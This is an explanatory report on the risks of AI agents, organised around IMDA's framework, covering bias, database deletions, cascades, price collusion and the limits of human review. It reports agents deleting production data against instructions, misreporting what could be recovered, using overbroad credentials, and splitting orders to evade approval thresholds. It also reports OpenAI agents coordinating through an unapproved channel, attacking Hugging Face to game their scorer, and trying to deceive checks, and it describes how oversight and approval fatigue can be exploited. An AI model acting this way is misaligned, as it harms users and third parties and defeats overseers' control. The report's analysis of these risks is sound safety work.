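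Success rates also count all failures equally. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic, so deployers should measure everything the agent does during a task as well as its final result. An agent that accidentally cancelled another patient's scan before booking the right date for Mdm Goh would still pass a test that checks only her booking. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it works alone.

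### How a skewed score becomes a skewed decision

An agent that books every appointment correctly can still treat people unfairly. If a chatbot ranks job candidates, a recruiter still decides whom to invite. An agent can invite the top candidates and reject the rest itself, so any bias in the ranking directly affects who gets an interview.

A cut-off can turn a small bias in scores into a large difference in who gets an interview. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, half from each of two equally able groups, and the agent invites the 100 with the highest scores to interview. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, but the agent's model gives everyone in the first group two extra points. About 59 invitations then go to the first group and 41 to the second. Applicants in the first group are about 40% more likely to get an interview, even though a recruiter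 comparing two candidates would hardly notice a two-point difference.

Bias can also affect what an agent does before it scores anyone. IMDA notes that an agent may call tools in a biased way. A grants agent might request extra documents more often from applicants with foreign names, causing some of them to miss the deadline. A procurement agent might look up references only for suppliers it recognises. In both cases, the final comparison could look fair despite the earlier bias.

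### Experiments on hiring

Researchers usually test for hiring bias by giving a model identical résumés under different names. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé and rated her as more qualified, but recommended lower pay. A company that checked only its hiring rates might conclude that women had an advantage and miss the difference in pay.

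Studies differ on whether the models favour men or women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reviews an earlier test in which seven of ten models showed significant bias against men in at least one of healthcare, finance and construction. Other work has found bias against women, and the paper suggests that the result may depend on how researchers frame the task and on gendered language in the job description. A company would therefore have to test its own agent with its own job advertisements, because it cannot correct for bias by adding a fixed number of points to one group's scores.

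These experiments mostly measure a model's judgement of a résumé, not the actions of a complete agent. Their results also need to be compared with the behaviour of human recruiters. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites evidence that recruiters on real platforms sent people from immigrant and minority backgrounds 4% to 19% fewer messages. An agent could be fairer than the recruiter it replaces, but a company that uses one agent for every vacancy would repeat the same bias in all of them.

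### Experiments on products and suppliers

Measured effects are larger when agents choose what to buy. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials. For 14 of them, a higher customer rating raised a product's chance of selection by 30 to 80 percentage points. Llama 4 Maverick favoured cheaper products by 93 points. The effects were much larger than in humans.

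Although it is often sensible to prefer cheap, highly rated products, the study points out that customer ratings can be a poor guide to quality. New suppliers also have few ratings or none, so an agent that treats ratings as decisive would exclude these suppliers and give them no chance to earn better ratings.

A familiar brand name can bias a model just as strongly. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) gave three models sets of ten skincare products that differed only in brand name, with one real brand and nine fictional ones. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials, whereas random choice would have selected it about 10% of the time. The test was extreme, and a shopper with no other information might also prefer a brand that certainly exists. In procurement, though, the same preference could keep a small supplier from winning a contract on equal terms.

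Shopping agents can choose products for reasons unrelated to the products themselves. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that a product's position in the list strongly affected how often agents chose it, and that different models favoured different positions. Telling an agent to ignore position did not significantly help. Sellers could also gain 2.5 to 6 percentage points of market share on average by having another AI system rewrite their product descriptions.

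Agents show similar biases when they choose their own tools. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) asked two OpenAI models to choose between tools with nearly identical descriptions. The models chose a tool more often when praise was added to its description, and the praise sometimes led them to a tool whose limits were too low for the task. Putting the limits in separate data fields helped the models choose a capable tool, but adding sales text beside those fields reduced or erased the gain. Wang suggests that tool directories should hide sales text from agents and randomise the order of their listings. A procurement department could do the same with bids, which would be more reliable than instructing its agent to be fair.

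### X0PA's checkpoints in recruitment

X0PA sells recruitment software with agents that match candidates to vacancies and conduct interviews. In its case study for Version 1.5, the company says it is gradually introducing the agents to existing customers and wants the agents to support human decisions, not replace them. Recruiters and hiring managers must approve the shortlist and the final selection.

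X0PA's agents provide a matching score and the reasons for each ranking. The company also trains recruiters to recognise cases that the agents handle poorly. An agent may misread an unusual career path, or be less confident in assessing a candidate with little work history. An interview agent may miss aspects of a candidate's communication style or industry-specific knowledge. Recruiters can override a recommendation, and X0PA can use their feedback to improve the system.

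These checkpoints are at the right stages, because that is where a score becomes a decision about a person. They would work less well if recruiters saw only the candidates the agent had selected. If the agent gave a mother returning to work after six years a low score because of the gap in her employment, a recruiter who approved its list of ten strong candidates would never learn that she had applied. Recruiters should therefore also review a random sample of rejected candidates.

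The feedback needs checking too, because biased recruiters could teach the agents their biases through overrides. Biased agents could also influence recruiters. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* cites research in which biased recommendations from language models changed people's decisions. X0PA's case study gives no figures for how often recruiters overrule the agents or how different groups fare. A customer could test the agents for bias by submitting the same application twice with only the name changed.

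### Two deleted databases

IMDA's first example of disruption is an agent that deletes a production codebase. The best-known real cases involve production databases, which can be harder to replace. Programmers usually keep several copies of their code, but a database of customer bookings changes every minute, so even a recent backup may be out of date.

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was using it to build an application, Fortune (2025) reported. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and, according to his company, SaaStr, had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. But no software enforced the freeze, and the agent had direct access to the live data because the application used the same database for development and for real customers.

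The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and recovered it. When he asked for an explanation, the agent said that it had panicked after seeing empty query results. That is weak evidence of what went wrong, since IMDA warns in Version 1.5 that a model's stated reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. The shared database better explains why the mistake did so much damage. Replit now connects its agent to a separate development database, so the agent's changes during development do not directly affect live data.

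The second case occurred in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it in a single nine-second request.

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, the company that hosted the database. While trying to fix an unrelated problem, the agent found an access token on the user's computer that gave access to everything in the PocketOS account. Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project, but the steps for creating a token did not make it obvious which kind to choose.

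Railway already delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours, but the agent used an older programming interface that deleted data immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to that interface and to the backups. The delay doesn't depend on the agent behaving well, so it protects customers even if an agent has the wrong token and a mistaken plan.

PocketOS got its data back, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) mentions significant data loss, but that claim comes from an AI-generated summary dated the day Crane announced the recovery. It also records a 30-hour outage. A rental company that turned customers away during that time because it couldn't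 see its bookings lost their business, even though the data was later restored.

Both companies recovered because copies of the data survived, not because the agents stopped or repaired the damage. The incidents also show why IMDA prefers limits that software enforces. IMDA warns in its OpenClaw case study that an agent may bypass or "forget" safeguards that exist only in its instructions.

### How repeated requests overwhelm another system

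An agent can also disrupt an external system by overwhelming it with requests, which is IMDA's other example. Version 1.5 treats this as a reason to rate agents with access to outside services as riskier.

Suppose a courier's booking system can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives eight. A fault slows it down, and requests begin to time out. If a retailer's agents retry each failed request three times, the system may receive up to 32 requests a second, more than three times its normal capacity. More requests then fail, and the agents send more retries. Customers with no connection to the retailer can't book deliveries either.

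IMDA recommends rate limits, which cap how often an agent can use a tool, and alerts after several failed attempts. The retailer could also make the software wait longer before each retry, such as one second, then two, then four. The courier can set its own limit on the retailer's requests, but if the agents use up that allowance, urgent bookings from the retailer's staff will fail too.

An agent that retries a request can also carry out the same action twice. If the courier accepts a booking but its reply gets lost, the agent may assume the request failed and book another van. In UndoBench, a 2026 test that Wang and colleagues cite, simple retries after a lost reply duplicated the action in 53% of trials. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique code that lets the receiving system recognise and ignore a repeated request. In LIMBO, another test from 2026, adding a key to every change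 cut the rate of duplicates from 28% to 4%.

Choosing the key takes more care with agents than with ordinary software. A conventional program retries by sending the same request, but a language model writes the request anew and may word the delivery note differently. If the software calculates the key from the request's text, the reworded booking gets a new key and the courier sends two vans. The retailer should base the key on something the agent does not write, such as the return number in the retailer's database.

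## What changes when many agents work together?

When several agents share a job, one agent's output becomes another's input, so a mistake can spread before anyone sees it. In Version 1.0 of the framework, IMDA calls this a cascading effect and lists it as one of two system-level risks. The other is unpredictable outcomes, which can occur when agents compete or coordinate in ways nobody intended. IMDA's example is a factory where separate agents manage the machines and the inventory. Together they may give one machine or resource too much or too little priority and cause a bottleneck.

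Organisations still have good reasons to use several agents, which can specialise and work in parallel. IMDA adds in Version 1.5 that each agent can have its own narrow permissions, and its OpenClaw case study advises against a single "all-powerful" agent. A retailer could let one agent read complaints and another make payments, so that a malicious complaint does not directly reach the agent that controls the money. Splitting the work this way limits the damage any one agent can do, but it gives the agents more opportunities to misunderstand one another.

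### How one misread number spreads

In both versions, IMDA illustrates a cascade with a hallucinated inventory figure that leads to orders for too much or too little stock. Suppose a retailer has 1,200 kettles and needs 300 more to reach 1,500. Its stock agent misreads 1,200 as 120 and passes the figure to a purchasing agent, which orders 1,380 to make up the apparent shortfall. The retailer ends up with 2,580 kettles, 1,080 more than it wanted. At S$25 each, the surplus costs S$27,000. Meanwhile, a pricing agent may have raised the price because kettles seemed scarce, which makes the surplus harder to sell.

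The purchasing agent calculated the order correctly and may have stayed within its permissions. A second agent that checked the order against the same stock figure would approve it, because 120 + 1,380 is 1,500. A useful check needs information that did not come from the stock agent.

| Check | What the software compares | Effect on the kettle order |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The stock agent's figure with the inventory database | 120 does not match 1,200, so the purchasing agent never receives it |
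| Change | Today's figure with yesterday's stock minus sales | Yesterday's 1,230 minus 30 sales should leave 1,200, so the software rejects 120 |
| Order size | The order with a normal maximum of, say, 500 | The software holds the order for a person to review |
| Warehouse space | The delivery with free space for, say, 800 kettles | The retailer can stop the delivery, but may owe the supplier a cancellation fee |

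The checks on order size and warehouse space would miss the opposite mistake. If the retailer had 120 kettles and the agent read 1,200, the agent would place an ordinary order for 300, leaving the retailer with only 420. The source and change checks would catch both mistakes before anyone ordered anything.

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation whose analysis IMDA cites in Version 1.5, gives a larger hypothetical example. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) imagine a forecasting agent that misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". One agent then places rush orders for materials, another reorganises the factory and books overtime, and a third reserves trucks and warehouses.

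They recommend testing the forecasting agent on charts in many formats and checking whether the later agents would question a tenfold jump in orders. A company could also plant the error in a sandbox, add up what it would cost, and time how long a manager takes to trace it.

The case is invented, so it isn't evidence of how often cascades occur. Its central assumption is that agents tend to accept one another's mistakes. This fits the 95 failed multi-agent runs that Wang and colleagues examined, in which agents rarely acted on contradictory evidence.

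### Speed, sprawl and agents at cross purposes

In Version 1.5, IMDA treats cascades as a danger for single agents too. The speed and volume of decisions make one agent hard to supervise and a cascade hard to stop. If each of the retailer's agents takes half a minute, the order for 1,380 kettles could reach the supplier within two minutes, long before a manager who reviews stock once a day would see it.

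Multi-agent systems also spread data more widely, because agents often share their context, memory and intermediate results. If the refund agent passes Ms Tan's whole file to a courier-booking agent that needs only her address, a weakness in that agent exposes her payment history as well.

Agent sprawl occurs when an organisation accumulates agents without managing them centrally. If a marketing employee builds an agent with access to customer orders and then leaves, the agent may keep running with that access although nobody is responsible for it. IMDA also warns that older and newer agents may not communicate well. It recommends issuing every agent's identity and permissions from one central system, so that the organisation can spot anomalies and remove identities it no longer needs. The system would still not cover an agent that staff switch on inside a vendor's product without telling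 anyone.

Agents can miscoordinate when they interpret the same words or request differently. In another example from Reid and colleagues, an agent managing a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is no longer about to fail. A communications agent takes this to mean that the repair is complete and tells residents to use electricity normally. The surge in demand causes a worse blackout. Nothing in the grid agent's message was false, so a fact-checker would not have flagged it.

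Conflict arises when agents have different goals. IMDA's example is a support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. The support agent could promise a customer a refund that the other agent refuses.

Reid and colleagues show how such a conflict could escalate. A retailer tells one agent never to run out of stock and another to keep little money tied up in stock. The cash agent delays orders, so the stock agent marks every order as critical. The cash agent then requires the chief financial officer's approval for orders above $10,000, and the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. The retailer loses its bulk discounts and has both shortages and surpluses, although both agents meet their targets. More accurate agents would not solve this, because the retailer gave them incompatible goals.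 A manager has to decide how much cash the retailer will spend to avoid running out.

### Why testing each agent alone is not enough

Reid and colleagues write that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." An agent's behaviour depends on the messages it has already received, and testing one agent with prepared inputs does not reproduce those messages. The number of possible situations also grows quickly. If each of five agents can respond to a request in three ways, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations of responses, and 243² = 59,049 possible sequences after a second round.

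Some failures occur only when agents work together. Suppose a bank uses five agents to look for fraud, and each misses 10% of fraudulent payments when tested alone. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.001% of fraudulent payments will get past all five (0.1⁵). If the agents use the same underlying model and share a blind spot, they may all miss the same 10%. The individual test results would be identical in both cases, so the bank would have to compare which payments each agent missed. Reid and colleagues call this problem monoculture collapse, and warn that even models from different companies can share weaknesses because their training data overlap.

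Agents may also agree with one another too readily. If one agent confidently recommends a poor plan, another may endorse it, and a third then sees two agents in favour. Testing a single agent cannot reveal this problem.

In other cases, agents fail to anticipate what the others will do. Reid and colleagues imagine a forecast that demand for old games consoles will surge by 300%. An inventory agent orders a large quantity based on current prices, while a pricing agent raises prices by 250%. Customers lose interest just as the consoles arrive. Either response might have made sense if the other agent had done nothing.

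Reid and colleagues therefore recommend testing the whole system in stages. A company starts with simulations and a realistic sandbox, then runs a small pilot, and finally deploys the system with monitoring. If the company changes an agent's instructions or adds a tool, it has to test again.

Each stage can miss problems. A short simulation may end before the agents have adapted to one another, and a pilot with many human supervisors may hide problems that appear once the supervisors leave. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor. For example, a company that sees 1% of runs fail and chooses a factor of five would plan for 5%. But the company chooses the factor by judging how realistic its simulation is, so an overconfident company will choose one that is too small.

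Their analysis assumes that one organisation controls all the agents. IMDA notes in Version 1.5 that agents crossing organisational boundaries are harder to test, especially when an organisation cannot see inside the other party's system. For instance, a retailer can't test a competitor's pricing agent in its own sandbox.

### Can pricing agents collude without instructions?

IMDA's example of collusion is pricing agents at different organisations that observe each other's prices and settle on higher ones instead of competing. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025), which IMDA cites, defines algorithmic collusion as learning algorithms producing prices above the competitive level without being programmed to. The sellers make no agreement with each other, and such conduct is legal in most jurisdictions.

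The best evidence from a real market predates language-model agents. In German towns with two competing petrol stations, margins rose by 28% when both adopted pricing software, according to a study that Bichler and colleagues cite. Margins did not rise where a station had no local competitor. This suggests that the increase came from how the two programs responded to each other, since software that was just better at judging demand should have helped a lone station too.

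Language-model agents can produce the same effect in experiments. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave each of two competing firms an agent told to maximise long-term profit. The instructions did not suggest collusion, and the agents could communicate only through their prices. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. They rose further when the prompt emphasised long-term profit again than when it mentioned that lower prices could increase sales. A manager could easily write either prompt without thinking about competition law.

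Fish and colleagues also tested why the agents kept prices high. They returned to an earlier point in the experiment and replaced an agent's reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so concern about price wars was at least part of the cause. In their August 2026 revision, they report that the main result also holds with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

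Real competitors may use models from different companies. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026, Pusan National University) tested markets of four sellers using the cheapest models from four providers, set to the least reasoning the providers allowed. Each product cost 1.00 to supply. The competitive price was 1.33, and a monopolist controlling all four sellers would have charged 2.05.

High prices are hard to maintain in such a market. If all four sellers charge 2.05, each earns 0.20 per round. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others hold theirs earns 0.34, and its rivals' profits fall to 0.08. Lee measured how far the sellers resisted this temptation with a collusion index:

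Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 at the competitive profit of 0.08 and 1 at the monopoly profit of 0.20, so an average profit of 0.14 gives 0.5. Over 200 rounds, markets in which all four sellers used Claude reached 0.79, compared with 0.72 for Gemini and 0.24 for DeepSeek. GPT markets did not score above zero, but their prices drifted above even the monopoly level, which drove buyers away.

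Mixing models did not reliably restore competition. Mixed markets that included Gemini, which set the highest opening prices, were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models. But a market with one seller per model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the largest share of the extra profit, followed by Claude, although Gemini did the most to raise prices. A regulator that looked only for the first seller to raise its price could therefore miss the seller that gained the most.

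Collusion was easier to disrupt in other experiments. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents built on DeepSeek-R1 and varied their planning horizons, their data and the number of sellers.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two alike, both planning for the long term | 22% |
| Two, one of them planning for the short term | 10% |
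| Two, one with less information about past prices | 7% |
| Two, one using a larger model than the other | 21% |
| Three alike | 36% |
| Four alike | 11% |
| Five alike | 3% |

The sharp fall in collusion between three and five sellers is reassuring for crowded markets, but the number of sellers needed to restore competition probably depends on the model. Lee's four-seller markets were still highly collusive with Claude and Gemini.

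It is also unclear whether telling agents not to collude works. *Institutional AI* (2026) studied pairs of firms that chose how much of two products to sell. It builds on an earlier experiment in which such firms divided the market between them without communicating. According to Lee, a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but enforcement from outside the agents did. However, Keppo and colleagues found that agents using GPT-5-mini did respond to instructions to avoid collusion. A retailer should therefore not rely on an instruction in its pricing agent's prompt to prevent collusion.

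### How far laboratory markets resemble real ones

These experiments are much simpler than a real market. In Lee's, the same four sellers each sell one product and have equal costs, demand never changes, and everyone sees every price. A real kettle seller has many products and may not know its competitors' costs. High prices can also attract new sellers, which the experiments do not allow.

Bichler and colleagues argue that collusion between algorithms in a simple market is a strong sign that it may occur in more complex ones. But they also cite studies in which the collusion disappeared when the algorithms explored more prices, or when researchers moved them out of the market they had trained in. They say the size of the threat is disputed.

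Field evidence cannot yet show whether language-model agents collude on prices. Keppo and colleagues say companies have started using them for pricing too recently to provide enough public data. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI pricing tools, though this does not show that any of them has colluded. The experiments show that language-model agents can keep prices high without being instructed to, but they do not measure how much customers now overpay.

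A deployer may also have little reason to investigate, because collusion increases its profits at its customers' expense. A competition authority could still question it. Fish and colleagues cite a warning to companies from Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, that blaming the model does not amount to compliance.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The pricing agents had no way to send each other messages. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to do so, and hundreds of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

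On 8 July, OpenAI started launching tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them began using a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack.

The agents divided up the work and together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agent that started the main board passed its findings to a second agent, which had more computing budget left. The second agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often delegated parts of their work. When METR sampled 30 agents at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. Some agents joined experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, because the results would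 help the group.

They were apparently trying to pass the test. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and they looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. They did this even though they recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks. They also worked hard to deceive a check that, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented.

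OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the model that mainly drove the incident was a research prototype the company did not intend to release.

METR's figures are approximate. Its records were missing a small part of the activity, and there was so much to analyze that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that, except where noted, the report omits nothing important to its conclusions as a result.

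Even a retailer with only five agents could wrongly assume that they are isolated, as the laboratory did when it tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands. Two agents that can both write to the same customer file can leave each other messages there, even if nobody has connected them. In the incident, OpenAI's agents caused harm by cooperating effectively. Reid and colleagues largely set this danger aside in 2025, when they expected most organisational risks to come from agents that were not capable enough.

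### Keeping vendors' agents on their own platforms

MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, limits which agents can interact. Many of its software vendors now include agents in their products. In its case study for Version 1.5, MSD says that by default these agents must stay within their own vendor's platform and cannot act freely across the company's data and systems.

MSD reasons that each vendor has tested its agent on its own platform, but perhaps not in combination with other vendors' agents. The standards for connecting platforms are still immature. If one vendor's agent makes a mistake, the restriction keeps it from changing records on another vendor's platform.

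The drawback is that agents cannot complete a job that spans several platforms unless MSD approves an exception. If a new scientist joins the company, for example, an agent on the personnel platform can prepare her file, but it cannot ask agents on the IT and finance platforms to create her accounts and set up her pay. Reid and colleagues cite this kind of handover as a reason companies want to connect their agents. Under MSD's default, an employee or conventional software has to pass on the details. An employee might notice a wrong start date, but might also mistype a correct one.

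MSD says the restriction preserves the productivity benefits of the uses it has approved, but does not publish how much time employees spend on these handovers. The restriction also does not cover agents on the same platform. The retailer could adopt MSD's rule and still receive 1,380 kettles if one vendor supplies both the stock agent and the purchasing agent.

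## Why might human oversight fail?

Several of the safeguards above depend on a person to catch the agent's mistakes, such as the clerk who approves large refunds or the recruiter who checks a shortlist. If that person approves everything, the safeguard does nothing. Making people "meaningfully accountable" is one of the four areas of guidance in both versions of the framework, although IMDA does not list weak oversight among its five harmful outcomes. MDDI also warned at the January launch that more capable agents make it harder to hold people accountable.

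IMDA gives three reasons in Version 1.0. An agent works out its actions as it goes, so nobody can check them all in advance. Several organisations may share responsibility for the agent. People are also prone to automation bias, which grows as agents become more capable. In Version 1.5, IMDA adds that agents act too fast for people to stop every harmful action, and that having to watch them continuously can cause automation bias and alert fatigue.

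Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from too many warnings or requests. For example, a clerk might approve a refund because 40 more are waiting. Sending the clerk fewer requests would help, but the clerk might still show automation bias by trusting the agent too much and approving a refund because the last 500 were correct.

### How much time review takes

Suppose the refund agent takes 2,000 actions a day, including looking up orders, making payments and sending emails. If a clerk needs two minutes to review each action, reviewing them all takes about 67 hours. The retailer would need more than eight clerks working eight-hour days without a break. Reviewing 5% takes about 3.3 hours, which one clerk can manage.

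Reviewing only a sample of an agent's actions saves work but lets errors through. If 20 of an agent's 2,000 daily actions are wrong and a clerk reviews a random 5%, the clerk will see one wrong action on average, and none on more than a third of days. A single disastrous action has a 95% chance of going unreviewed.

Random samples are much better at revealing common faults than rare ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that if a quarter of cases fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. By the same calculation, a 1% failure rate would require 459 audits, or about 15 hours at two minutes each. Finding one failure also doesn't correct the others.

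The retailer could instead review the 5% of actions that look most suspicious. This would catch more of the large or unusual refunds, but an undeserved S$40 refund that looks ordinary would never reach the clerk. It is safer if the clerk spends most of the time on suspicious cases and some on a random sample.

AI companies already review only a small fraction of their agents' activity. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's monitoring systems flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. OpenAI's reports imply that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 internal coding runs receive further review. At these rates, oversight depends mainly on whether the automated monitor flags the right cases.

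Reviewing an agent's actions afterward cannot prevent them. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database in nine seconds, so a supervisor who read the log a minute later could only have started the recovery sooner.

### How people supervise coding agents

The best data on approvals come from programmers, who were among the first to use agents heavily. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approved 97% of its requests to carry out an action but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. Most individual actions are harmless, so a high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness.

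Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught six commands that the check missed, so using both would have blocked 943.

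The testers also refused dangerous commands less often as a session went on, from about 17% of them early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits alert fatigue, although the testers with the longest sessions may also have been less careful from the start.

Anthropic ran the study on its own product and used it to justify making the automated check the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose company's data is at stake. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss. Willison agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make them safe, but notes that the check still misses 11% of dangerous commands.

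Experienced users supervise AI agents differently from new users. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users.

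Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but the interruptions do not show that users stopped the harmful actions. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow or did too much (17%).

The same study looked at agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. People appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are harder to spot. Claude estimated these figures, and Anthropic could not see whether a company had other checks.

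### Experiments on automation bias

People are less likely to correct a machine when doing so takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data using suggestions marked as coming from AI. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work or when they viewed AI more favourably.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, a study by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), 36 people who could program in Python each supervised a coding agent through six tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

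Participants found and fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company therefore cannot find weak reviews by asking reviewers how confident they are.

A visible failure made participants more alert, but apparently not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small and some tasks were much harder than others, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

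Clearer displays do not necessarily make human oversight more reliable. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues gave 12 people a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Participants judged 77% of results correctly with this display and 73% with an ordinary record of the agent's steps, but the study was too small for that difference to be meaningful. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. The researchers suspect that the new display's green check marks, which could be wrong, contributed to the higher confidence.

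Supervising an agent is even harder for people who have their own work to do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that users must pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe. The paper also warns of anchoring, in which people who see an AI system's decision before making their own are more likely to agree with it. For example, a clerk who sees the agent's decision to refund S$400 before opening the order may look for reasons to agree.

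### Do checkpoints and short requests work?

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, such as final decisions in healthcare, and for irreversible ones, such as deleting data, making payments or sending messages. It also suggests approval for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.

Checkpoints for irreversible actions can take little staff time. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls it studied were irreversible. At that rate, 16 of 2,000 daily actions would need approval, which would take a clerk about half an hour. But if a refund agent's 2,000 actions include 400 payments and 400 emails, approving all 800 at the same pace would take about 27 hours, so the retailer could approve only some of them.

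Checkpoints during a task can also save time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) asked 48 people to supervise agents and repair their mistakes. Participants finished 13.5% sooner with checkpoints at calculated intervals than when they checked only at the end, because they had less work to redo. Thirty-nine of them preferred the intermediate checkpoints. The benefit would probably be smaller with an agent that makes fewer mistakes.

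A checkpoint can still fail when each step looks harmless on its own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Planted text leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a short approval request gives the user no reason to refuse.

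In one study of four kinds of approval request, 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The description and the tool's exact inputs | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
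| The inputs, the user's original instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect of the steps | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

In Version 1.0, IMDA told organisations to keep requests "short and clear" and to avoid long logs, but in this experiment people made better decisions with the long log than with the short description. Version 1.5 adds that the request should make the risk clear, which is closer to what worked best. The retailer's clerk needs to read "this refund is ten times the price of the returned item", even if that makes the request longer.

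The advantage of the last design over the log may be due to chance. Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than a clerk would normally see, which probably made the volunteers more alert. The descriptions in the experiment were also correct. When Hossain and colleagues tested the software meant to produce them, it detected 89% of 120 violations, so a real reviewer would sometimes receive a reassuring summary of an unsafe action.

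Attackers may try to exploit tired reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks meant to cause approval fatigue or produce harmless-looking summaries. For example, a fraudster could send the retailer 100 trivial complaints before the one that matters.

### What override rates and response times reveal

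In Version 1.5, IMDA advises organisations to track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions. A low rate may mean that reviewers approve actions without thinking, but it may also mean that the agent's actions rarely need correcting.

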